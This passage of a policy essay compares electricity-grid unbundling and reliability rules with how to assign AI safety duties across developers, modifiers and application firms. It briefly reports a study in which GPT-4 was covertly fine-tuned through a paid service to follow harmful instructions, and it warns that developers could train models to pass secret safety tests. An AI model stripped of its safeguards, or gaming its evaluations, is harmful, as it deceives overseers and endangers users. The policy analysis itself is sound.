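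The last option lets the parent keep the most, and France chose it for EdF's grid. Britain reached a similar arrangement with Openreach eight years later. In Germany, events mattered more than the law. RWE insisted in 2008 that it would not sell its grid, but sold about three-quarters of it in 2011.

### Costs, prices and investment

Separation was supposed to make power cheaper, and it does seem to have made power cheaper to produce. American regions moved to market-based operation at different times between 1999 and 2012. Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, compared hourly demand, output and generating costs in regions that had switched with those in regions that had not yet switched. Markets cut production costs by 5%, mainly by running cheaper plants in place of expensive ones. Trade between areas rose by 25%, and the cost of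 running expensive plants when cheaper ones were available fell by 16%. Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram (2007) found that plants in restructured states also spent less on labour and other non-fuel costs for the same output.

Customers may not have received the savings. In *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, MacKay and Mercadal (2022) followed American utilities from 1994 to 2016. They matched each utility in a deregulated state with utilities that had similar types of power station in states that kept regulated prices, so that a change in the price of gas would affect both groups alike. Costs fell in the deregulated states, but between 2000 and 2016 the gap between retail prices and the cost of generation widened by $15 a megawatt-hour, or 19% of the 1999 price. About $9 of that increase arose in the wholesale market, where generators sell their power.

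MacKay and Mercadal blame market power. A handful of generators still dominated most areas, and higher profits attracted few new ones. Many utilities had moved their power stations into sister companies and then signed long contracts with them, so customers were still buying from the same group years after the formal separation. *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices* therefore measures what happened when regulators removed price controls before competition had arrived, and is weaker evidence about opening the wires. The result is also disputed. Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* cites the economist Jim Bushnell, who observes that price rises in restructured states look much like those elsewhere if California is excluded.

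The evidence on investment is less favourable to full separation. *The Trade-off Between Static and Dynamic Efficiency in Electricity Markets* (Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt, 2011) covers 16 European countries from 1998 to 2007. Yearly investment in power stations and lines averaged 8.8% of the industry's existing assets. Ownership unbundling reduced that rate by about five percentage points, and setting up a wholesale market increased it. The published version, *Ownership unbundling and investment in electricity markets* (2013), adds a year of data and reaches the same conclusion.

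The estimated fall from 8.8% to below 4% is large enough to raise some doubt. Spain separated its grid and had the highest investment rate, at 30%, while Germany and Austria kept theirs integrated and had some of the lowest, at 4%. The estimate therefore rests on changes within each country over a few years, when governments were often also privatising and changing price rules. Gugler and colleagues lagged their variables and tested for reverse causation, which helps, but the direction of the effect, which agrees with Grajek and Röller's finding on telephone companies, is more believable than its size.

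### The blackout of 2003

When one integrated utility built the plants, ran the lines and decided how much spare capacity to keep, it was clearly responsible for a power cut. Once different firms did these jobs, each could assume that another was looking after reliability. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which the utilities had founded in 1968, wrote common reliability rules for the industry, but compliance was voluntary.

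On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, the alarm software failed in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy, and the operators didn't notice. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The regional coordinator, a separate organisation, was having trouble with its own monitoring software and couldn't warn FirstEnergy in time. A fourth line failed at about 4:06, and by 4:13 about 50 million people across parts of eight states and Ontario had lost power.

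U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable. A summary of the Task Force's findings groups the causes into four: FirstEnergy didn't understand its system, didn't know what was happening on it and hadn't trimmed its trees, and the regional coordinators gave inadequate support. An integrated monopoly could have made the first three mistakes just as easily, and these were failures on the wires, which restructuring had left as a monopoly. So the blackout is poor evidence that competition made the grid unsafe. But it did show that a voluntary rule gave little protection when following it cost money and breaking it mostly harmed other companies' customers. According to ACHR News' *Task force issues final report on 2003 blackout* (2004), the Task Force called the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts.

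The inquiry's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC then chose NERC as the official standards body, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

### A named function for each duty

Mandatory rules need someone to obey them, and by 2007 companies came in many shapes. Some owned lines and plants, some only plants, and some ran lines that belonged to others. NERC dealt with this by dividing the work of running a grid into functions and attaching each standard to one or more of them. Every firm above a certain size must register for the functions it performs, and the register is public. These are some of the main ones:

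| Function | What the firm does | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Watches a whole region | Order other firms to act before a failure spreads |
| Balancing authority | Matches supply to demand | Hold reserves in case a large plant fails |
| Transmission operator | Runs the lines | Keep power flows within safe limits |
| Transmission owner | Maintains the lines | Keep trees away from them |
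| Generator owner | Maintains the plant | Protect it from freezing |
| Generator operator | Runs the plant | Follow the grid's instructions |
| Distribution provider | Delivers power locally | Disconnect some customers automatically in an emergency |

If a utility sells a power station, the buyer takes on the generator's duties and the utility keeps those for its lines. An integrated utility registers for several functions and owes the same duty for each plant as an independent rival does. Two firms can split a function if they agree in writing who does what and tell NERC. A scheme that assigned AI duties by function could borrow all three features.

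Its weak point is that teams drawn largely from the industry draft the standards. A standard passes only with two-thirds support in a weighted vote of groups such as line owners, generators and large customers. FERC can approve a standard, reject it or order NERC to write one on a given subject, but can't write one itself. The 2003 inquiry raised concerns about NERC's independence from the companies it oversaw and called for a different way to fund it. The 2005 Act funded NERC through FERC-approved charges on electricity users, but didn't change who drafts the standards.

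There is a good case for this, because few people outside the industry know how a grid behaves, but the handling of cold weather is the best evidence against it. After power stations froze in Texas in 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended that owners protect them, and NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Utility Dive (2021) counts four episodes in ten years in which cold-weather failures put the grid at risk. S&P Global (2021) reports that NERC was still working on a mandatory standard when the last and worst of these occurred, and that FERC approved it six months later, in August 2021.

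### Texas, February 2021

The Texas grid has few links to neighbouring grids, so it could import little power during the February 2021 storm. Its operator ordered 20,000 megawatts of power cuts, the largest such order in American history, to prevent a total collapse. FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (2021) says that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days. The state later counted 246 deaths.

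According to FERC's preliminary findings, 1,045 generating units across Texas and parts of neighbouring states broke down, cut their output or failed to start. Gas-fired units were 58% of them, wind 27%, coal 6% and solar 2%. Frozen equipment caused 44.2% of the failures and fuel problems 31.4%. Gas supply accounted for 87% of the fuel problems, or about 27% of all failures.

Daily gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half. Freezing at gas industry sites caused 43.3% of the decline. Power cuts at those sites, some ordered by the grid operator, caused another 21.5% and so contributed to the gas shortage at power stations.

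Politicians and the press argued over which industry was to blame, and the data partly support both sides. Freezing at the power stations was the larger cause, and 81% of those failures happened at temperatures the plants were supposedly designed to withstand. Protecting four types of component would have prevented 67% of them in the Texas grid. But even a perfectly insulated gas-fired station can't run without gas, so a duty on generators alone would have left more than a quarter of all the failures unaddressed.

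High prices had not solved the problem either. Wholesale power sold at the legal limit of $9,000 a megawatt-hour for days. A 500-megawatt plant that ran for 72 hours at that price took in $324 million before fuel costs. The chance to earn that much did not persuade enough owners to prepare, because a freeze this severe is rare and most of the harm from plant failures fell on people who had no say in the matter.

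In June 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which required the power and gas industries to prepare for winter. It assigned oversight of power stations to the Public Utility Commission and of gas to the Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry.

| Date | Power stations | Gas suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | FERC approves the federal standard | No federal equivalent |
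| September 2021 | | Draft rule includes an opt-out with a $150 fee |
| October 2021 | State rule adopted, with work due by December 1 | |
| November 2021 | | Final rule on which sites are critical, with a narrower opt-out |
| August 2022 | | First winter-proofing rule adopted |
| December 2022 | | Known faults due for repair |

Under the draft that Courthouse News describes, gas operators had to prepare for winter unless they applied for an exemption and paid $150. Senators from both parties attacked the draft, and people often describe the opt-out as a way to pay to avoid winter-proofing. The Railroad Commission's chairman, Wayne Christian, objected that $150 was the standard charge for any application. He said in the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Texas Establishes First of Its Kind Designation of Natural Gas Facilities* that the commission could refuse an exemption.

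He was right about the fee, but the commission still narrowed the exemptions after the criticism, according to Reform Austin's *Texas Regulators Narrow Exemptions to Natural Gas Critical Infrastructure Rule*. World Oil's *Texas regulator closes gas-winterization loophole* (2021) describes the final rule. The most important sites, including more than 19,000 leases, couldn't opt out. The rule exempted tens of thousands of leases with small old wells, which together produce 1% of the state's gas. Operators in between could apply for an exemption. Exempting the small wells was sensible, since winter-proofing them would have cost a lot and secured little gas.

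The delay did more harm than the opt-out. Freestone County Times' *RRC's Commissioners Approve Final Rule to Weatherize Natural Gas Supply for Emergencies* (2022) calls the August 2022 weatherization rule the state's first for gas facilities. Generators had therefore spent a whole winter under a binding duty before gas suppliers had one. The gas rule was also looser. It required operators to take measures suited to each site, whereas by autumn 2022 the generator rule specified the weather each plant had to withstand.

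The gas industry's lobbying probably explains part of the difference. When the rule passed, TXOGA (2022), the state's oil and gas association, said many operators had already taken measures, called winter-proofing "just one element" and listed the generators' own preparations among the others. But the boundaries between regulators explain at least as much. Federal reliability law covers the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid. NERC's list of functions doesn't include gas wells, even though the grid depends on them, so no federal body could order their owners to insulate them.

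An AI law could leave a similar gap. A regulator might be able to require a hospital software firm to prevent dangerous failures, but have no authority over the developer of the model the software runs on. The firm could comply fully and its software could still fail when the developer suddenly changes the model. Some gas-fired power stations keep oil on site in case their gas supply stops. The firm could likewise keep a second developer's model ready, though it would have to test its product on both.

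## Choosing which layer carries a safety duty

Harm from AI, like the Texas power cuts, can depend on several firms. If software that drafts doctors' notes records the wrong dose of a drug, the developer's model may have misread a unit, the firm that built the software may never have tested it on children's doses, or the doctor may not have checked the note. A lawmaker has to decide who must prevent the error, and economists who study accident law have a standard starting point for that decision.

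### The least-cost avoider

The least-cost avoider is the party able to prevent a given harm most cheaply. The American judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book on accident law in fifty years.

Suppose either of two firms could prevent a harm that would cost 100, the developer for 30 and the application firm for 50. The law should make the developer prevent it. If both firms take precautions, the application firm's 50 is wasted, and if neither does, somebody loses 100. The developer may pass the 30 on in its price, so giving it the duty doesn't determine who pays in the end.

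The approach works less well when neither firm knows what prevention would cost the other. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that both firms then do too little, because a firm that prevents an accident also spares the other firm a lawsuit. Suppose either firm can prevent a harm of 100 by spending 40, and each thinks a court is equally likely to blame either of them. A firm that waits pays nothing if the other acts, and 50 on average if the other doesn't. If the firms behave alike and can't coordinate, each acts only 20% of the time, because at that rate waiting also costs 40 on average. As a result, there is a 64% chance that neither acts.

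A large enough fine for failing to act, whether or not harm follows, removes the reason to wait. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa therefore prefer regulation to liability in these cases, though they leave aside the risk that firms capture the regulator. Their argument is strongest for strangers with no time to talk, such as the crews of two barges about to collide. A developer and its customer could agree in their contract on who checks what, though small customers usually have to accept standard terms.

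Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run. Liability suits harms that the firm understands better than officials do, provided the firm has enough money to pay and victims can identify it, while regulation suits the opposite case.

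Ability to pay matters most for the largest harms. Suppose a firm with €10 million in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing €10 billion of damage. Removing the risk is worth €10 million to society. But the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is €10,000, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Small harms can escape liability because the victim doesn't know the cause. For example, a job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application, and so may never sue.

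Lawmakers often need both liability and safety regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that using them together is generally better than relying on one, because officials know too little to set the ideal rule and firms escape some of their liability.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Looking for a single least-cost avoider makes sense when one firm's precautions can replace the other's. But often a product is safer when both firms contribute, and a duty on one then changes what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds some safety into a general model and a specialist that adds more while adapting it for one use, such as medical screening. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms split the revenue in proportions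 they agree on in advance.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it contributes:

developer's earnings = share × safety − (developer's contribution)²

specialist's earnings = (1 − share) × safety − (specialist's contribution)²

Reaching a safety level of 1 would cost 1 if one firm did all the work but 0.5 in total if two firms each did half, so neither firm should do it all.

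Suppose the developer and the specialist split revenue evenly. With no rule, each contributes 0.25, safety is 0.50 and each earns 0.1875. If the developer contributed nothing, the specialist would still contribute only 0.25, because that amount maximizes its own profit. Safety would fall to 0.25 and the developer would earn 0.125, so it keeps investing.

Now suppose a law requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the firms had already reached. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.49 or leave the market. It stays, because supplying 0.49 takes 0.2401 of its 0.245 share of the revenue and leaves it 0.0049. The developer collects 0.245 without spending anything. The rule lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, which Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

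The table compares several rules, still assuming an even revenue split. Laufer and colleagues' formulas give the results for a floor of 1 on the specialist alone and for a floor on the developer alone.

| Rule | Developer contributes | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
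| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a weaker floor does more damage. Any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop investing, and safety drops to the floor, a loss of up to a quarter. A floor at or above 0.5 can't reduce safety, because the specialist has to reach at least the old level. The risk therefore comes from laws that require slightly less safety from application firms than they and their suppliers already deliver.

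The table also fits much of the lobbying over the EU AI Act. The developer and the specialist each earn most when a strict duty falls only on the other, but both earn more with floors on both than with no rule. Without a rule, both would gain if they each promised to invest more, but the specialist moves last and would break its promise, so floors are needed to make the promises binding. A firm that asks for a duty on itself may therefore want its business partner to have one too, rather than be acting out of public spirit or to hurt rivals.

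### How the firms share the revenue

The figures for the 0.49 floor depend on the even split, which the firms might renegotiate once the rule takes effect. In the appendix that proves their example, Laufer and colleagues let the firms choose the split that maximises their combined earnings. The developer's share rises to 351/400, or about 88%. The developer contributes 0.245, almost as much as before the rule, and earns 0.36995. The specialist contributes the other 0.245, which costs exactly what its 12% share brings in, so it earns nothing. Safety still falls to 0.49, but the developer keeps investing, which it does not do under the even split.

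A specialist with any bargaining power would refuse that deal. If the firms chose the split that left them equally well off, the developer would get 25.5% of the revenue under the same formulas. It would contribute nothing, safety would again be 0.49, and each firm would earn about 0.125, a third less than with no rule. Safety therefore falls under all three ways of sharing the revenue, but the developer doesn't always gain. Under the equal-payoff split, both firms would lobby against the weak rule.

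Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety floor on the specialist backfires whenever both firms get part of the revenue. They also simulated nearly 50,000 cases in which firms invest in performance as well as safety, and found backfiring there too. But the proof applies only if the developer was already investing in safety because it brought in revenue. Customers pay much more for a medical tool that gets doses right than for a model that refuses to help strangers build weapons, so a developer guided only by sales has little investment in such refusals to withdraw.

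### A model without backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result. In its example, competing travel agencies use one developer's model as a chatbot, which may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, and the developer bears none directly. The developer first decides how much safety data to collect. Each agency then negotiates its fee, decides how much data of its own to add, and competes for customers.

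An agency's accident cost per sale is

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the agency's own data, n is the developer's, b is the amount at stake and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, which makes the developer's general data less useful than the agency's own. Each agency has a target for the total and makes up whatever the developer leaves. If the target is 100 and the developer's data is worth 60, the agency adds 40. If the developer's data were worth only 30, the agency would add 70.

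A legal floor of 90 changes nothing here, because every agency already reaches 100. A floor of 120 forces the agencies to collect more, which makes the developer's data more valuable to them. The developer therefore invests at least as much as before, and safety does not fall.

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost formula and not modelling competition or bargaining in detail. Competition can't be the main reason, since his result holds even when the agencies' products are poor substitutes for each other. Two other assumptions matter more. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds a fixed amount whatever the developer does, so only the law can make it fill a gap, whereas Tsoy's agencies do so without a legal requirement. The models also differ in when the firms bargain. Laufer and colleagues fix the split before anyone invests, so a developer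 that cuts corners keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the firms set the fee after the developer invests, so a worse AI model earns a lower fee.

In Laufer and colleagues' example, changing only the timing keeps a safety floor from backfiring. The developer now invests first, and the specialist then pays it a negotiated flat fee equal to half the specialist's earnings before the fee. With no rule, the developer contributes 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.5, so safety is 0.75. A floor of 0.74 on the specialist no longer gives the developer a reason to stop investing. If the developer stopped, the specialist would have only 0.19 to share instead of 0.5, and the fee would fall from 0.25 to less than 0.10.

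Tsoy's model is closer to a market where developers can change their prices at any time and customers can tell how safe the AI is. Laufer and colleagues' version is closer to one with long revenue-sharing contracts, or one where customers can't judge safety and pay the same whatever the developer does. An official worried that a safety rule could backfire should therefore ask how developers and application firms set their prices, which is easier to find out than how much each spends on safety.

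The developer in Tsoy's model may still invest too little, because it pays the whole cost of its safety work and captures only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose ρ is 0.5, and the developer charges flat fees and wins half the gain in bargaining. While the agencies are also investing, it collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The agencies make up the difference, so safety doesn't suffer, but each pays for work the developer could have done once. A moderate minimum safety requirement for the developer would avoid this duplicate spending, which supports the case European small firms made for duties on their suppliers.

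Strict floors on either layer cut profits, and Tsoy warns that agencies might then give up the model or the developer might leave the market. He also finds that dividing an existing liability between the developer and the agencies changes only the fees, not safety or anyone's profits. This matches the earlier example where a cloud passed on the whole cost of a safety check.

Both models assume that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic harm, so they are most useful for everyday failures that cost somebody in the supply chain money. The models reach different conclusions about a weak duty on application firms alone, but neither gives a reason to worry about adding a moderate duty on the developer.

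### Firms that modify models

Many firms fall between the original developer and the seller of a finished product because they change the model itself. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines firms and individuals who fine-tune someone else's model or connect it to tools and programs that extend what it can do. Such changes can undo the original developer's safety work. In one study, researchers used OpenAI's ordinary paid service to covertly fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions. In another, training on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards.

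Modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which most such modifications raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing power would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If a rule requires testing only the original model, the tests can miss abilities that someone adds cheaply later.

The main argument for direct duties on those who modify models is that a regulator could act against the person who made a dangerous change, instead of relying on the original developer to notice it. Direct duties also prevent a developer from evading the law by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent is forbidden to do. Even a duty to register would let officials know who is modifying powerful models.

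The main argument against placing safety duties on people who modify models is that there are so many of them. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Most modifiers are small, and compliance costs could drive some out and leave the market to larger firms. Many also can't see enough of the original model to know what they have changed. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, though it is difficult to prove that a modification caused a particular harm.

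Lawmakers could instead make the original developer responsible for what others do to its model. Developers already limit fine-tuning, watch for breaches of their terms and test what a modified model might be able to do. But a developer responsible for every customer's changes has reason to forbid them, and if it sells its own applications, the ban would also weaken its competitors. It may have to store and read customers' conversations to monitor how they use the model. None of these controls works once the developer has published the model's weights.

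Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original developers and people who modify their models, binding duties on original developers to plan for modifications, and close monitoring to see whether modifiers need direct duties too. They also sketch a narrow version of direct duties that would apply only if the law already covered the original model, and only to modifiers who had knowingly weakened its safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to believe their changes created an unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register and show that the modified model was still acceptably safe.

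This test would spare almost every start-up that trains a model on its own contracts or medical notes. But it would miss a firm that weakens safeguards by accident and never finds out, so the original developer needs a duty to warn customers about risky changes and to test for them where it can. The test would also apply only to changes to models the law covers, so someone who strips the safeguards from a foreign open-weight model outside the law would have no duties, however dangerous the result. Criminals won't register, but a duty to register would let the authorities punish a modifier before any harm occurred.

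### Matching the duty to the harm

When placing a duty, it helps to ask who can foresee the harm, who can prevent it, and who can pay if it happens. Who can foresee it depends heavily on the type of harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which judges a product where people use it, with the newer practice of testing a general model for dangerous abilities. The same humanoid robot endangers frail residents in a care home and maintenance staff in a factory. It needs different safeguards in each place, and its maker can't list the dangers without knowing where it will be used.

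A model's ability to help design a bioweapon changes little from product to product, and the developer can test for it before any product exists. Safety engineers also worry that systems sharing a design will fail in the same way at the same time. If 200 products use one faulty model, each seller sees only a few odd errors, and only someone who receives reports from many sellers can see the pattern.

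Liability can provide much of the protection when the responsible firm could pay for the harm and victims could prove their case. When nobody could pay, the safety duty has to apply before any harm occurs.

| Harm | Who can see it coming | Who can stop it | Who can pay | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model helps a novice make a weapon | Developer, by testing | Developer, by blocking requests and users | Nobody in full | Developer: tests before release |
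| An open-weight model does the same | Developer, before publishing | Developer, but only before publishing | Nobody in full | Developer: tests before publishing |
| Someone strips a model's safeguards | The modifier, and the developer if it hosts the model | The same two | Often neither | Modifier, if it acted knowingly; developer: limits on fine-tuning |
| A hiring tool rejects older applicants | Seller and employer, by checking results | Seller and employer | Usually the employer | Seller: tests for bias; employer: checks and liability |
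| A medical tool records wrong doses | Seller, by testing; hospital, in use | Seller and hospital | Both, through insurance | Seller: approval by the medical regulator; liability for both |
| One model fault spreads through many products | Developer, or a regulator that collects reports | Developer | Developer, up to a point | Developer: fix the fault and warn customers; sellers: report errors |
| A hostile group rents computing power to train its own model | Cloud, from the customer's identity and the scale of use | Cloud | Nobody in full | Cloud: identity checks |
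| A smuggler diverts chips to a banned buyer | Exporter and chip maker | Exporter before sale, chip maker through tracking | Exporter, through fines | Exporter: licence; chip maker: tracking |

Where more than one firm appears in a row, each needs a named task, or each may wait for another to act. For the hiring tool, the seller can test for bias across thousands of sample applications, but only the employer can see whether it is turning away older people in a particular office. A law that required both to "prevent discrimination" would encourage each to rely on the other. Requiring the seller to test before sale and the employer to check results every few months would give each a task that only it can do well.

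The firm that can prevent a harm is sometimes the least able to pay for it. If a two-person start-up sold medical software to fifty hospitals, a lawsuit after the first serious error would bankrupt it without compensating most of the patients. The law could move the duty to the hospitals, which have money but can't repair the software. Keeping the duty on the start-up and requiring it to carry insurance would leave responsibility with the firm that can fix the software, and would give the insurer a reason to ask how well the start-up tests it.

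## Writing safety duties that are hard to use against rivals

A safety duty can fall on the right firm and still help that firm hurt a competitor. A cloud provider is well placed to check who rents its machines, but it could also delay a rival lab by checking it slowly. How much harm it can do this way depends largely on how the law words the duty.

### What research on capture suggests

Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991) treats capture as a problem of hidden information. An industry knows more than the lawmakers who regulate it. The agency in between may learn some of what the industry knows, so a firm can gain by persuading the agency to keep quiet. The abstract of their 1988 working paper recommends reducing what interest groups stand to win or lose from regulation. In their model, this means rewarding regulated firms less for cutting costs, so that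 they gain less by hiding their true costs. This also gives the firms less reason to be efficient.

Fast appeals also reduce what a cloud gains by refusing to serve a rival. In the earlier example, a cloud that owned Lab A raised their joint profit from 800 to 1,200 by refusing Lab B, which had nowhere else to go. If those are yearly figures and an appeal restores Lab B's service after 36 days, the refusal adds about 40 instead of 400. The cloud then has much less reason to lobby for the power to refuse.

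In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a 2013 book on capture, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no rule. They suspect that strong capture is rare. Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 and costs 60. If lobbying distorts it in a way that wastes another 25, the rule still has a net benefit of 15 and is worth repairing. If the distortion wastes 45, repeal is better.

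They also think industry now tries to weaken rules more often than it tries to build barriers against newcomers. Anthropic's draft bill, with its lightly policed audits, fits that pattern, and a drafter who looks only for barriers would miss it.

Early radio regulation supports Carpenter's warning against inferring capture from who benefits. In 1927 American regulators refused to widen the radio broadcasting band, which protected existing stations, and the decision became a textbook case of capture. But Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

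Some scholars recommend dividing oversight between agencies, because a firm must then win over several. Moss and Carpenter point out that this could backfire in a complex industry, where officials depend on firms because they lack expertise. AI is probably such an industry, so one well-staffed testing body looks safer than two weak ones.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a different remedy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would let a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, join negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and sue under the same law. Firms might capture the group too, so other groups must be able to compete for its place. Their article *Tripartism* (1991) describes how the threat of entry can be enough. In the early 1980s an Australian consumer federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees. The standards body still warned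 it when other committees mattered, because it expected trouble if the federation found out later.

Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique, objects that they underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Giving groups full access would also be dangerous in AI, since a test file might explain how to get a model to help with a weapon. A narrower version would let groups see every refusal and the reasons for it, but not the test files.

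The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* gives governments a first screen for rules that limit the number of suppliers, what suppliers may do, or their incentive to compete. UK government guidelines also cover effects on customers' choices and on firms' ability to introduce new technology. A safety rule that fails these tests can still be worth having, but its drafter should look for a less restrictive version.

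### A checklist for drafters

| Device | Tactic it blocks | Cost to safety or speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the result and leave the method open | Writing one's own process into law | Officials need longer to judge an unfamiliar method | Nobody can measure the result |
| Increase duties with capability or scale | Loading fixed costs on small rivals | A small firm with a dangerous model may escape | Firms split up or stop growing at the line |
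| Apply one test to a firm's own units and its customers | Strict checks for rivals and light ones for one's own lab | The firm's own urgent work waits in the same queue | The firm charges a high fee and pays it to itself |
| Let no firm decide who is a safe customer, and require reasons and appeals | Refusing a rival on a pretext | A dangerous customer may stay connected for longer | The appeal outlasts the rival's money |
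| Have a neutral body hold confidential data | Learning a rival's plans from its safety tests | Thieves gain another target | Staff take what they know to a new employer |
| Assign duties by function | Moving a duty to customers or a sister company | Integrated firms file more paperwork | The list omits a function that matters |
| Pay for shared tests with public money | Selling rivals a test designed around one's own product | Public testers may have a queue | The budget falls short and firms offer to fill the gap |
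| Set review dates | Keeping an outdated rule that protects one's position | Firms may put off spending until the review | Lobbyists let a good rule lapse |

Safety duties are harder to use against rivals when they set a required result and let firms choose how to reach it. The FCC's telephone standard named four harms that equipment must not cause and left the design to manufacturers. An equivalent rule for AI would cap the share of dangerous test requests a model may answer, without specifying a filter. The test requests must stay secret and change often, or developers will train their models to pass. Where nobody can measure the result, the law has to prescribe a process, but it can accept any other process that a firm shows to be as good.

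**Scale.** A sudden threshold can stop a firm from growing. Suppose a duty costs $2 million a year and starts at $100 million in revenue, and a firm earns 10% on its sales before that cost. At $99 million in revenue, it earns $9.9 million. Past the threshold, it must reach $119 million before it earns that much again. If the duty instead cost 2% of revenue above $100 million, up to $2 million, the firm would gain from every extra sale.

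A firm's size is a better basis for paperwork duties than for duties about dangerous abilities, because a small but well-funded lab may also build a dangerous model. Duties about dangerous abilities should depend on what the model can do. The law also needs to stop firms from splitting up to stay small. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips counts linked data centres together, and Morrison Foerster notes that it also applies when someone changes a chip's use after the original sale.

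A promise of equal terms like Openreach's can still put rivals at a disadvantage, because the same price can cost the company's own business less. Suppose a cloud charges every lab 6 per unit for a safety check that costs the cloud 2. Lab B's costs rise by 6. The cloud's own Lab A also pays 6, but 4 of that is profit for its parent, so the group's costs rise by only 2. The ratio is three to one, more than the two-to-one condition requires. The law should therefore cap the fee at the cost of the check.

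Vague rules give private firms discretion over whom to refuse, even when nobody intended it. The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. A company could meet that standard in many ways, some much harder on its competitors than on its friends. Published criteria leave less room for this, and a deadline for deciding appeals limits what a firm can gain by breaking them.

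**Confidential data.** Companies often promise to keep customers' secrets from their own product teams, but outsiders can rarely see whether they do. When Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networking equipment, in 2020, China's competition authority required it to protect other companies' confidential information and to keep its processor and networking teams separate. According to the OECD, the authority has since reportedly opened a case into whether Nvidia broke its commitments. A neutral body with no products has much less use for other companies' secrets.

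A register could assign duties by function, as NERC's does for the electricity grid. The functions could be training a model, modifying one, renting out computing power, selling a product and using one. Google would carry all five sets of duties. Someone needs the authority to add functions to the list, because NERC's list did not include gas wells.

If ten developers each spend $3 million building the same safety test, replacing their versions with one public test that costs $5 million saves $25 million. It also removes a fixed cost that could keep an eleventh developer out of the market. A small levy on revenue could pay for the public test without giving any single firm influence over its contents.

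**Review dates.** Moss and Carpenter cite Livermore and Revesz, who argue that later reviews make capture more expensive because a firm has to defend its gains again. Suppose a firm can spend $20 million to win a favourable clause worth $30 million over six years. It would gain $10 million. But if the clause is reviewed after three years and defending it costs another $20 million, each three-year term is worth only $15 million and the firm would lose money on both. The review should require officials to publish a decision, and the rule should stay in force until they do. Otherwise opponents could end the rule by delaying the review.

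### Tight rules and new dangers

Limiting a regulator's discretion also makes it harder for the regulator to react to something new. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that wide discretion invites capture, but narrow discretion leads regulators to enforce the rulebook and ignore better solutions. Close contact with firms also has both a benefit and a risk. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, those that regulated few companies in a single industry, with the same inspectors visiting repeatedly, tended to cooperate with firms instead of prosecuting them. The same conditions make it easier for firms to capture or corrupt officials. A regulator of about five frontier labs would meet most of these conditions.

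The best compromise is to fix the procedure in law and leave the technical content open. Congress or a parliament would decide who sets a test, what evidence counts and how quickly a firm gets an answer. The regulator could then change the test itself within days. An emergency order could take effect at once but expire after, say, 30 days unless officials publish reasons for renewing it.

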